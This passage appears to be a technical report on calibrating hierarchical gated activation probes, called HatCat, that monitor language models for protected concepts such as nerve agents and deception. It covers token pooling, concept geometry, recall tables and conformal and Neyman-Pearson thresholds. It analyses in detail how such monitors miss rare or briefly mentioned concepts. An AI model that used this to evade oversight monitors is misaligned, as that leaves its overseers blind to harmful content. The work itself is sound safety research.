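Each of HatCat's probes reads one specific layer of the model, so a gate and its children may read different ones. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) measured how well concepts stand out at each layer of a model, using the share of a concept's tokens that scored above 98% of unrelated tokens on a set of labelled images. The share rose with depth and levelled off in the middle layers, where it averaged only about 40%. A gate on an early layer could therefore miss an occurrence that a leaf probe on a middle layer would catch. The study didn't pair broad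 concepts with narrow ones, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Placing the gate early also doesn't save any of the model's own computation.

A gate that averages token scores can miss a concept that appears in only a few tokens. Suppose a 500-token response about cooking contains five tokens about a nerve agent. If those five score 4 and the rest score −2, the average is −1.94, compared with −2 for a response without them. Ordinary variation between responses would exceed that 0.06 difference. Taking the highest token score instead of the average would give 4.

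Goldberg and colleagues found that detection from only the highest-scoring tokens achieved a higher F1 than averaging on all six main datasets. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Dataset | Average over tokens | Highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| COCO (images) | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces (images) | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Pascal (images) | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| PERSUADE (text) | 0.51 | 0.64 |
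| El Capitan (text) | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions (text) | 0.28 | 0.45 |

F1 doesn't measure recall alone, and averaging did better on McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes conversations. The difficulty for gates is that one parent concept can cover both concepts that appear briefly and concepts that run through a whole text. Most text about poisons is probably about poisons throughout, so averaging over the text may give the poisons gate its best overall score but still miss passing mentions of nerve agents.

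Using the highest score makes a gate more sensitive, but a single stray token can then open it, as under the stay-open rule. The threshold therefore has to be much stricter than for a single token, which reverses some of the gain in recall.

### What the geometry of concepts implies

The main reason for optimism about coarse gates is evidence that models represent parents and children in related ways. Park and colleagues (2024) studied this in Gemma and Llama-3, using over 900 related concepts from WordNet. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, summarise the result as a sum:

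corgi = dog + (corgi given dog)

The last term distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. A linear probe with weights w gives this sum the score w · dog + w · (corgi given dog). If w points exactly along the dog direction and the last term is at right angles to it, the probe gives every breed the same score, including breeds absent from its training data. In that ideal case, a parent probe would fire on rare children as reliably as on common ones.

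A real probe only approximates the dog direction. Suppose the shared part of the score is 3 and the threshold is 2. Training might leave common breeds with an extra term of 0.5, but nothing constrains that term for a breed outside the training data. If it is −1.5, the total is 1.5 and the gate stays closed.

Park and colleagues also took their measurements quite far from a gate's input, in the model's unembedding. The unembedding holds one fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the model uses it to choose its next token. Sakata and colleagues point out that this restricts the method to single-token concepts. The method doesn't show what happens in the middle layers when a passage implies a concept without naming it.

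Sakata and colleagues come closer because they use activations from intermediate layers and concepts that span several tokens. They learned a linear map from the activations for a child ("Osaka") to those for its parent ("Japan"), with separate maps for each level and subject area. From these maps they derived a direction for every parent, and assigned each child to the parent whose direction matched it best. They trained and tested on different branches. For example, the location maps were trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. They also trained a support vector machine, which is much closer to an ordinary probe.

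| Correct parent, Llama 3.1 8B | Their method | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | 68% | 55% |
| Research topics | 52% | 36% |
| People | 89% | 63% |
| Organisations | 93% | 72% |
| Organisms | 72% | 55% |

The transfer to unseen branches is evidence that a parent's direction can extend to children outside the training data. But these figures are well short of the 95–99% a gate needs, even though Sakata and colleagues kept only the facts that the model got right in a multiple-choice test. The support vector machine did worse in every area, despite being trained on some of the test data. So hierarchical information can be present in the activations without an ordinary probe finding it.

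Their accuracy records which parent scores highest, whereas a gate compares one score with a threshold, so it doesn't measure gate recall either. The right parent could come second and still exceed its threshold, or come first and fall below it. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) proposes that each attribute has a direction and a cut-off, and that a concept is the region where all of its attributes exceed their cut-offs. A child has to meet all of its parent's conditions and some more, so its region lies inside the parent's. If models followed this exactly and a gate could locate the parent's boundary, the gate wouldn't miss rare children. How closely a trained gate follows that boundary has to be measured, and neither Park and colleagues nor Sakata and colleagues did so for rare concepts.

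### A sparse autoencoder with built-in gates

Muchane and colleagues used the "dog plus corgi" structure to design a hierarchical SAE that works very much like a two-level cascade. For each token:

1. The SAE scores all the top-level features and keeps the 32 strongest.
2. For each of those 32, it runs a small SAE on the part of the activations that belongs to that feature.
3. Each small SAE keeps its single strongest child feature.

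A hierarchical SAE with about 16,000 top-level features and 16 children for each has about 256,000 child features, but evaluates only 512 of them per token. Muchane and colleagues trained their SAEs on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, collected from Wikipedia articles. The hierarchical SAE reproduced activations better than a standard SAE with the same number of top-level features and had less absorption on the first-letter test. One version matched a larger standard SAE at a quarter of the compute. Many of the groupings look sensible, such as a "marriage" feature with children for divorce and engagement.

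These results show that gating can save a lot of compute without spoiling the overall reconstruction, but they provide almost no evidence about rare child features. A child feature can't be active unless its parent is, so the share of child firings with an active parent is 100% by construction. When the gate wrongly stays closed, the SAE never computes the child feature, so there is no firing to count. Reconstruction error doesn't reveal the loss either, because it averages over all tokens, and a concept on one token in 10,000 barely affects it. The gate also opens only the 32 highest-ranked parents, however high the others score, so it may well miss a concept mentioned in passing in a passage about something else.

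Grandien and colleagues tested a much smaller hierarchical SAE on images, with 361 top-level features. Parent and child features consistently fired together, as the design requires, but the children were often more abstract than their parents or had no clear meaning.

Cao and colleagues built Tree SAE, which also turns off a child feature when its parent is inactive. They explain how features can fire together without being related. For example, a "time" feature was weakly active whenever a feature for political words such as "Republican" fired. Another feature, with no apparent meaning, fired on 20% of all tokens and so appeared to be the parent of most of the others. Used as a gate, this feature would have excellent recall but save little compute.

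### The gate-by-concept recall table

The ungated run that measures overlap on one path can find these problems if it is extended to every gate and every protected concept, and if it also records how often each gate fires. In a hierarchy like *sumo-wordnet-v4*, with up to 3,167 gates above the bottom level and 11 protected concepts, the full table has about 35,000 cells. Filling it takes little compute because each occurrence goes through the model only once.

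Part of such a table might look like this, with invented numbers. Bold cells are the gates on each concept's path, and the number of labelled occurrences is in brackets.

| | Physical world | Substances | Poisons | Minds and agents | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 30% | 9% | 1% | 35% | 40% |
| Recall for the gate's own concept | 98% | 98% | 97% | 98% | 97% |
| Nerve agents (200) | **98%** | **97%** | **95%** | 20% | 45% |
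| Food tampering (200) | **96%** | **71%** | **94%** | 38% | 35% |
| Deception (200) | 12% | 2% | 0% | **96%** | 61% |
| False persona (40) | 5% | 0% | 0% | **55%** | 95% |

The lowest bold cell in a row limits that concept's path recall. The substances gate limits path recall for food tampering to 71%, even though the gates above and below it both have high recall. Moving the poisons gate directly under the physical world gate would remove this limit, but the poisons gate would then run on more traffic.

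A gate that fired at random would have a recall equal to its pass rate, so each cell needs comparing with the pass rate above it. The information gate fires on 45% of nerve-agent occurrences but also on 40% of everything, so it is hardly connected with nerve agents. It fires on 95% of false-persona occurrences, far above its pass rate, while that concept's assigned parent, minds and agents, catches only 55%. Giving the concept a second parent under information would probably recover most of those misses, although with 40 occurrences the figures are rough.

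Reading down a column helps distinguish a gate that is bad overall from one that is a bad match for a particular concept. If a gate does poorly on every protected concept beneath it, its threshold is probably too high or its layer is unsuitable. If it fails on only one, as the minds-and-agents gate does here, the likely causes are missing training examples for that concept, its place in the taxonomy, or text that mentions it only briefly.

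The scores of the missed occurrences narrow this down further. If they fall just below the threshold, lowering it a little may be enough. If they look like the scores of unrelated text, lowering the threshold that far would let nearly everything through, and the gate itself needs to change. The operator can then try the likely causes one at a time:

- Add examples of the concept to the gate's training data and retrain it.
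- Train the same gate on other layers.
- Replace the average over tokens with the highest scores.
- Give the concept a different or additional parent.

The operator should remeasure the whole column after each change, since helping one concept can hurt another. The occurrences used for these repairs can't also serve as calibration positives, because the repaired gates will probably do better on them than on new traffic.

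## Setting one gate's threshold from positive examples

After any repairs, the operator has a finished gate and a fresh set of calibration positives, and still has to choose the threshold. The example here is the physical-world gate and nerve agents, since a top-level gate is the simplest case: every occurrence reaches it. α stands for the highest miss rate allowed at this gate alone. (The gates on a path have to share a limit, which the next section deals with.)

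1. Collect n calibration positives that played no part in training, repairing or choosing the gate.
2. Run the gate on each one and record a single score per unit, for example per response.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, so that s₁ is the lowest and sₙ the highest.
4. Work out a rank k from n and the error limits, without looking at the scores.
5. Set the threshold τ to sₖ, and let the gate fire on any score of at least τ.

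The procedure needs no negative examples. The operator measures the pass rate afterwards by running the gate on ordinary traffic. A poor gate gets a low threshold and a high pass rate, but the limit on misses still holds. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that guarantees of this kind hold even if the scores are random noise. The quality of the scores only affects whether the result is useful.

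With the threshold at sₖ, the gate misses k − 1 of the calibration positives. If k is chosen so that the fraction missed is just within α, such as 25 out of 500 for a 5% limit, the true miss rate often exceeds α. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this on 1,000 artificial datasets, each with about 500 examples of the class whose error rate they wanted to limit. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5% on that class, and cross-validation did no better. Two better rules for choosing k give different guarantees.

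### The conformal rule

The first rule comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s:

k = α(n + 1), rounded down

If a new occurrence is like the calibration examples and no scores are tied, its score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks when ranked together with the n calibration scores. The gate misses the occurrence only if its score is among the k lowest. The probability of that is k/(n + 1), which the rule keeps at or below α.

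With 20 positives and α = 5%, α(n + 1) is 1.05, so k is 1 and the threshold is the lowest score. The chance of missing the next occurrence is 1/21, or 4.8%. (Ties can only lower this, as explained below.)

The 4.8% miss rate is an average over both the 20 positives the operator might collect and the occurrence that comes next. But the operator collects only one sample and may then use the threshold for months. If that sample was unlucky, the gate misses more than 4.8% of occurrences on average for as long as the threshold is in use.

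For any miss rate x, there is a score below which a share x of all true occurrences fall. The gate's true miss rate exceeds x only if all 20 calibration positives scored above that point, which has probability (1 − x)²⁰. This probability is 36% for x = 5% and falls to 5% at x = 13.9%, so the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 13.9%. A gate that catches 20 out of 20 calibration positives could still be missing one occurrence in ten, and HatCat's 20 test positives per probe can't support a stronger claim.

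### The Neyman-Pearson rule

Tong and colleagues' own rule limits the chance that an unlucky sample produces a bad threshold. It is named after the Neyman-Pearson approach to hypothesis testing, which puts a hard limit on one kind of error and then minimises the other. They write the rule to limit false positives but note that the two classes can be swapped. A gate needs the swapped version, which limits missed positives.

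The derivation extends the calculation for 20 positives. Let q be the score below which exactly a share α of true occurrences fall. The true miss rate exceeds α only if the threshold sₖ is above q, which means that fewer than k calibration positives scored below q. Each one does so with probability α, independently of the rest, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution:

P(true miss rate > α) ≤ Σ C(n, j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0 to k − 1

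C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The operator takes the largest k for which the sum is at most δ.

For n = 500 and α = δ = 5%, the Neyman-Pearson rule sets k to 17, because the sum is 3.4% at k = 17 and exceeds δ at k = 18, where it is 5.6%. The conformal rule sets k to 25 (0.05 × 501 = 25.05, rounded down). The Neyman-Pearson threshold misses 16 of the 500 calibration positives, and the conformal threshold misses 24. The table compares the two rules at other sample sizes, again with α = δ = 5%.

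| Calibration positives | k, conformal | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% | k, Neyman-Pearson | Average miss rate, Neyman-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 36% | none | – |
| 59 | 3 | 43% | 1 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 5 | 44% | 2 | 2.0% |
| 200 | 10 | 45% | 5 | 2.5% |
| 500 | 25 | 47% | 17 | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 48% | 39 | 3.9% |

As the number of positives grows, the chance that the conformal threshold breaks the 5% limit approaches one half instead of falling, because the rule targets a miss rate of almost exactly 5%. The overshoot does get smaller, and the 95% upper limit on the miss rate drops from 13.9% with 20 positives to 6.7% with 500. The Neyman-Pearson rule targets a miss rate below 5% to allow for sampling error, and this margin shrinks as the sample grows. The margin lowers the threshold and raises the pass rate.

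Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, shows that the two rules are closely related. Any conformal threshold also bounds the true miss rate at a stated confidence level, but that bound is higher than the miss rate the operator asked for. The operator therefore has to choose which number to fix in advance. A protected concept should use the Neyman-Pearson rule, because the requirement is P(true miss rate > α) ≤ δ. The conformal rule is reasonable where only the average miss rate matters, or as a stopgap while the sample is small.

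### How many positives one concept needs

The most cautious choice available is k = 1, the lowest score. If even that fails, no higher rank can succeed. At k = 1 the binomial sum is just (1 − α)ⁿ, so the smallest workable sample is

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For the conformal rule, k reaches 1 when n is at least 1/α − 1.

| Miss rate limit α | Conformal rule | δ = 10% | δ = 5% | δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
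| 10% | 9 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 19 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 49 | 114 | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

(Tong and colleagues print two of these the wrong way round. The minimum is 29 for α = 10% and δ = 5%, and 45 for α = 5% and δ = 10%.)

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% (δ from 5% to 1%) takes about 50% more positives, whereas lowering the miss rate α from 5% to 1% takes five times as many.

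These are minimums, and an operator who can collect more positives should. With 59, the lowest-scoring example sets the threshold, so if one strange example scores close to ordinary text, the gate will let nearly everything through. With 93, the rule allows k = 2, so the gate can miss the lowest-scoring example.

Some published formulas require far more positives. Vovk gives a simple one based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average can stray from the true average. It requires more than 599 positives for a 5% limit at 95% confidence, and nearly 15,000 for a 1% limit. Vovk calls it "somewhat crude" and also gives the exact binomial version. The binomial sum takes one line of code, so there is little reason to use a looser formula.

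Labellers should settle every label before anyone sees the scores. Low-scoring positives are sometimes mislabelled, but an operator who rechecks only those will miss label errors among the higher scorers, and might also talk themselves into removing real occurrences that score low. This selective removal raises the threshold and invalidates the limit.

### Exchangeable and independent examples

The conformal rule assumes that the calibration positives and the next occurrence are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any of them would not change their joint distribution. Exchangeability makes all n + 1 ranks equally likely. It is a weaker condition than independent draws from one distribution, and it is the only condition conformal prediction needs (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). The Neyman-Pearson rule also needs the draws to be independent.

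An extreme case shows why. Suppose an archive holds exactly 501 occurrences of a concept. The operator picks 500 at random for calibration, and the one left over is the only one the gate will have to catch. Any of the 501 was equally likely to be left over, so they are exchangeable and the conformal guarantee holds. But they are not independent, because the 500 chosen determine the last. Once those 500 are chosen, the gate will either catch the last occurrence or miss it, so its miss rate is 0% or 100%. For α = 5% and δ = 1%, the Neyman-Pearson rule gives k = 14, and the chance of a 100% miss rate is 14/501, or 2.8%, nearly three times δ. The rule fails here because its binomial sum assumes independent trials.

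Clustering is a more likely problem in real calibration sets. Suppose an operator's 100 positives come from ten conversations, with ten nearly identical scores in each. The conformal rule gives k = 5, which puts the threshold among the scores of the lowest-scoring conversation. A new conversation is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 11, so the gate misses it about 9% of the time (1/11), not 5%. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 26%, the same as for ten positives. Even exchangeability fails here, because two examples from one conversation resemble each other more than either resembles an example from a new conversation.

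Counting independent sources corrects for this. The operator can take one positive per conversation, or combine each conversation into a single score if the conversation is the unit of analysis. Paraphrases that a language model made from the same few seed examples also form clusters, as do multiple prompts by one red-teamer. A file of 500 positives may therefore contain only a few dozen independent ones.

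Choosing the gate after seeing its calibration scores also breaks exchangeability. If the operator tries the gate on ten layers and keeps the one with the highest sₖ, the chosen gate will fit those positives better than new ones. The operator should choose the layer on separate data, as with the repairs. Differences between calibration data and live traffic are an even bigger threat, and a later section covers how to check for them.

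### Tied scores

When several positives tie at the threshold, it matters whether the gate fires at the threshold or only above it. Suppose 10 of 500 calibration positives score below 0.3 and the next 60 score exactly 0.3, so the 17th lowest score is 0.3. A gate that fires at 0.3 or above misses 10 positives (2%), while one that fires only above 0.3 misses 70 (14%).

Firing at or above the threshold is always safe for a limit on misses, because ties can only reduce misses (and raise the pass rate). Kramár and colleagues' rule uses a strict ">", as a lot of code does, so an operator who adopts it has to change the comparison to "≥" or move the threshold to just below sₖ. The strict comparison is the safe one for a limit on false alarms.

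Ties are unlikely in a probe's raw scores, common after rounding, and very common when a language model supplies the scores. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked commercial language models to score emails for phishing and got only 10 or 11 different values. With so few values, the threshold can only move in big jumps, so the pass rate may be much higher than the limit on misses requires.

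### Losses other than a single miss

So far each unit has been either caught or missed. Some units contain several occurrences. If a conversation mentions nerve agents in ten places, the operator may want to limit the share of mentions that the gate misses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the conformal rule to losses like this. Let Lᵢ(τ) be the loss on calibration conversation i at threshold τ, and B the largest possible loss (1 for a missed share). The operator picks the highest τ for which

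[L₁(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ) + B] / (n + 1) ≤ α

B stands in for the next conversation's loss, which is unknown but at most B. With 99 conversations and α = 5%, the missed shares can add up to at most 4, for example four conversations missed entirely or eight in which the gate misses half the mentions. If every loss is 0 or 1, the formula gives the same threshold as the conformal rule.

This method gives every conversation equal weight, however many mentions it contains. Hulsman, Comte and colleagues illustrate the difference this makes in a study of lung scans, described below. A detector finds 9 of 10 nodules in one scan and 1 of 2 in another. Its sensitivity is 83% when the nodules are pooled, but 70% when averaged over the two scans. Pooling can hide poor detection in a few scans or conversations.

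The guarantee again holds only on average over calibration samples. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 images to calibrate a detector of gut polyps to miss at most 10% of polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate on the remaining images averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, the miss rate exceeded 10% in about 45% of the splits.

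Lowering the threshold must also never increase any unit's loss. A missed share meets this condition, but a loss that adds a penalty for false alarms may not. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a case where the condition fails and the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever α the operator chose. They suggest replacing each loss with the worst loss at that threshold or any lower one, which restores the guarantee but is only practical if the original loss nearly met the condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead derives guarantees from stability, roughly how little the choice of threshold depends on any one example. For a gate, it's simpler to keep false alarms out of the loss and measure the pass rate separately.

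### What probability calibration adds

In machine learning, "calibration" also means adjusting scores to match real frequencies, so about 90% of the cases with an adjusted score of 0.9 should contain the concept. Platt scaling does this by fitting a two-parameter S-shaped curve to labelled examples, while isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases.

Neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression improves a threshold set by rank. A strictly increasing adjustment, such as Platt scaling with a positive slope, keeps the scores in order, so the 17th lowest score is still the 17th lowest. The threshold moves with it, and every decision stays the same. Luo and Zhou (2025) make the same observation about conformal risk control in *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation*. Isotonic regression can change decisions slightly, because each flat step gives different scores the same value.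 If the gate fires at or above the threshold, these ties can only let more through. In Bista and colleagues' phishing test, isotonic regression and a method related to Platt scaling led to the same decisions as the raw scores.

Adjusted scores help when the operator wants to compare or combine gates. A raw score of 0.3 may mean different things for the physical-world gate and the poisons gate. Platt scaling can put both gates on one scale, but only if it fits their scores to the same event, such as "this response is about nerve agents". If it fits each gate to its own concept, an adjusted score of 0.3 is the chance that the response is about the physical world for one gate and about poisons for the other. The fit also depends on the proportion of positive examples. A score of 0.9 fitted on equal numbers of positives and negatives corresponds to a probability of about 0.09% when the concept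 occurs in one response in 10,000.

Ranks are a simpler common scale and need no negative examples. The p-value of a new score is one plus the number of calibration positives that score no higher, all divided by n + 1. Vovk uses this p-value to define conformal predictors. At every gate, a p-value of 0.02 means that only about 2% of calibration positives score this low. The conformal rule is to fire whenever the p-value is above α.

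### Detectors calibrated on their positives

Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, applied the conformal rule to two public detectors for fire and smoke in camera images. Sandireddy randomly split 4,306 labelled test images in half, set the threshold from the images with fire or smoke in one half, measured misses and false alarms on the other half, and repeated this 200 times. In the results below, each image's score is its highest detection confidence.

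| Threshold | YOLOv8n: misses | YOLOv8n: false alarms | YOLOv5s: misses | YOLOv5s: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 17.3% | 0.7% | 8.4% | 0.9% |
| Fixed at 0.25 | 4.3% | 2.4% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| Calibrated, α = 10% | 9.8% | 1.3% | 9.9% | 0.8% |
| Calibrated, α = 5% | 4.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| Calibrated, α = 1% | 0.9% | 9.2% | 0.9% | 6.9% |

At the common threshold of 0.5, one detector missed twice as many fires as the other. One needed a threshold of about 0.28 to keep misses under 5%, and the other needed about 0.42, so no standard value would have suited both. The calibrated thresholds met every target on average, but the miss rate varied across splits with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, so some splits exceeded the 5% target.

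False alarms, which correspond here to a gate's pass rate, rose sharply at the strictest target. Sandireddy attributes this to images of fire or smoke in which the detector found nothing, even at a confidence of 0.001. No threshold can recover those images, and they use up some of the few misses that a 1% target allows, so the threshold has to drop low enough to catch nearly all the other hard ones. The 5% limit also held only for fire and smoke together. Both detectors missed more than 8% of the images that showed smoke alone, but lower miss rates on easier images offset this. High average recall can hide a missed concept in a gate in the same way, so the calibration positives have to be occurrences of the protected concept itself.

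Hulsman, Comte and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, calibrated a detector of lung nodules on CT scans, using the share of nodules missed per scan as the loss. On nodules marked by at least three radiologists, the detector reached 91.35% sensitivity with 2.25 false positives per scan. They describe this as generally more sensitive than individual radiologists, with slightly more false positives. But to find nodules that only one radiologist had marked, the detector had to produce a very large number of false positives. A gate will probably also produce many false positives when labellers disagree about its protected concept, because the doubtful occurrences tend to score low and so lower the threshold.

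Both studies used images and the average guarantee. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) is the closest test on activation probes. It applied the Neyman-Pearson rule at 95% confidence, but to false alarms instead of misses. For a probe that predicts whether a model will refuse a request, Gao had 372 independent negatives, and the thresholds for 5% and 10% limits gave false-alarm rates of 1.8% and 8.7% on the test data. For a probe that predicts whether an AI agent will carry out instructions planted in its input, there were 100 negatives, and the threshold for a 10% limit gave a rate of 18.7%. Gao calculates that a rate at least this high would have a probability of about 0.2% if the calibration and test data came from the same distribution, so the likely cause is a difference between the two, which the rule can't protect against.

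### When no threshold qualifies

With too few positives, k is zero and neither rule provides a threshold. In a fourth experiment, Gao had 23 independent negatives but needed at least 29, so the monitor's threshold was infinite and it never raised an alarm. This is safe when the goal is to limit false alarms, but an infinite threshold in a gate would hide every occurrence of the concept. A gate without a valid threshold therefore has to stay open. Sandireddy's rule does this by raising an alarm on every image when k is zero, and conformal risk control uses its most cautious setting.

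Holding the physical-world gate open for one concept would send all traffic to every probe directly beneath it. Putting that concept's leaf probe on an always-run list, so that it runs on all traffic regardless of the gates' outputs, takes much less compute. The gates then can't cause misses for that concept, but the leaf probe still can, and setting its threshold also requires positive examples.

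An operator can also accept a weaker claim. Twenty positives with the threshold at the lowest score support a 13.9% limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence, or a 5% limit at 64% confidence. Either claim is honest if the operator chooses it before seeing the scores and reports the limit with its confidence level.

Moving the threshold a little below the lowest score among the calibration positives probably reduces misses, but it doesn't improve the guarantee, because those examples contain no information about how many occurrences score even lower. A tighter guarantee requires an assumption about the shape of the score distribution. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) develops a parametric method of this kind for small samples. It seems risky for rare concepts, because the limit then depends on the lowest tail of the scores, where there are hardly any examples to check the assumption against.

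A threshold can meet the limit on misses and still save almost no compute. This happens if the 17th lowest of 500 scores is so low that 90% of ordinary traffic clears it. More positives would raise k a little, but they wouldn't make the gate better at separating nerve agents from ordinary text. The operator then has to either repair or replace the gate and calibrate it again on fresh positives, or leave the gate unchanged for other concepts and put the nerve-agent probe on the always-run list.

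## Setting all the thresholds on a path together

The path from the physical-world gate to the nerve-agent probe has four thresholds, and α and δ apply to the path as a whole. With both at 5%, the operator wants 95% confidence that the path misses at most 5% of nerve-agent occurrences. Applying the one-gate rule four times at 5% wouldn't achieve this, because four miss rates of 5% can add up to 20%. The operator can instead give each threshold a share of the limits, tie the thresholds together so there is only one number to choose, or search over combinations of thresholds and correct for the search. These procedures need very different numbers of calibration positives.

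### Splitting the limits

An equal split gives each threshold a miss limit of 1.25% and a 1.25% chance of exceeding it. The operator runs all four probes ungated on every calibration positive and applies the Neyman-Pearson rule to each probe's scores separately. Two sums then give the guarantee:

- If every threshold keeps to its limit, the path misses at most 4 × 1.25% = 5%, since a path can't miss more than its probes miss separately.
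- The chance that at least one threshold breaks its limit is at most 4 × 1.25% = 5%.

Neither sum assumes independence, so all four probes can use the same positives. Each probe needs

n ≥ log 0.0125 / log (1 − 0.0125) = 348.4

so the operator needs at least 349 positives. An uneven split needs more, because the probe with the smallest share determines the minimum. Giving the leaf probe 3.5% and each gate 0.5%, with δ still split equally, takes 875. (It may still be worthwhile if it saves enough compute, which a later section covers.)

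Splitting is wasteful because it assumes that no two probes miss the same occurrence and because each threshold has its own margin for sampling error. With 349 or even 500 positives, every threshold has to sit at its probe's lowest score on those positives. With 1,000, each probe can miss four, so the path misses at most 16, whereas the one-gate rule would allow 38 misses.

The main advantage of splitting is that the thresholds stay separate. An operator who retrains the substances gate has to recalibrate only that gate, and different gates can use different sets of positives. For whole responses, though, the first sum holds only under the look-back rule.

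*Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar split to give a weaker guarantee, a limit on the average miss rate. Its cascades narrow down a large set of candidate answers. To find a sentence that supports or refutes a claim, for example, a word-matching score that takes little compute discards unlikely sentences, and a neural network scores the rest. At each stage, a candidate gets a p-value, which is small if the candidate scores worse than nearly all the known correct answers. With m stages, the p-value is multiplied by m (the Bonferroni correction) and then compared with the permitted error rate. A stage can discard a candidate immediately, because no later score could reverse the decision.

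With four stages and a 5% limit, this means discarding any candidate with a p-value of 1.25% or less at any gate. This is the same as splitting the limit equally and applying the conformal rule at each gate, and it needs only 79 positives. Fisch and colleagues also use the Simes correction, which discards more candidates but isn't valid for every kind of dependence between stages.

They tested the method on question answering, fact checking and drug screening. The table compares the cascade with its final model used alone. The last column is the number of scores the cascade computed, as a share of the number computed when every stage runs on every candidate.

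| Task | Target recall | Candidates kept, final model alone | Candidates kept, cascade | Scores computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 90% | 198.0 | 235.1 | 59% |
| Fact checking | 99% | 17.8 | 18.0 | 92% |
| Fact checking | 90% | 4.0 | 3.8 | 73% |
| Drug screening | 90% | 84.1 | 147.8 | 84% |

The cascades met their recall targets on average over 20 random splits of the data, where recall means keeping at least one acceptable answer. They skipped fewer scores as the target got stricter, and at 99% the fact-checking cascade skipped only 8%. Fisch and colleagues warn that the correction becomes more conservative as the number of stages grows, especially when the stages' scores are highly dependent. Both conditions probably apply to a path of concept probes.

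### One setting for the whole path

The second procedure avoids the split by reducing four thresholds to one setting, t. It works as follows:

1. Before looking at the calibration positives, the operator fixes a rule that gives all four thresholds for any value of t. At t = 0 every probe fires on everything, and raising t never lowers a threshold.
2. The operator runs all four probes, ungated, on every calibration positive.
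3. For each positive, the operator records T, the highest setting at which the complete path would still flag it.
4. The operator applies the one-gate rule to the values of T. If the rule gives rank k, the path runs at the kth lowest T.

Thresholds never fall as t rises, so an occurrence that survives one setting also survives every lower setting. The path at setting t therefore misses an occurrence exactly when its T is below t, so the whole path is equivalent to a single gate with score T and threshold t. If the calibration positives and future occurrences are independent draws from one distribution, so are their values of T, because the operator fixed the rule for the thresholds in advance. The one-gate guarantee then applies unchanged.

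Nothing in the proof depends on how the probes' errors are related, because any overlap is already reflected in T. With α = δ = 5%, the procedure needs 59 positives, the same as a single gate. It would still need 59 if the path had forty gates. (To ensure that a highest surviving setting exists, the operator can restrict t to a finite grid, such as 1,000 values.)

This example uses ten positives and invented numbers. Each cell shows the highest setting at which that probe alone would fire, and T is the lowest value in the row.

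| Positive | Physical world | Substances | Poisons | Nerve agents | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.51 | **0.09** |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 7 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
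| 9 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

At t = 0.09, the path catches all ten positives. Ten positives are too few to establish a 5% limit on the miss rate, but they are enough for a 26% limit at 95% confidence. At t = 0.12, the second-lowest T, the path misses positive 4 at the substances gate, and the limit rises to 39%. The operator has to choose between the lowest and second-lowest T before seeing the table.

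When the unit is a response, T depends on the rule for combining tokens. Under the same-token rule, the operator takes the lowest value across the four probes for each token, then the highest of these across the response. Under the look-back rule, the operator takes the highest value across tokens for each probe, then the lowest of these four values. Under the stay-open rule, the simplest way to find T is to try each setting on the grid. The proof covers all three rules because lowering the thresholds never removes a flag under any of them.

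### Choosing how the thresholds rise

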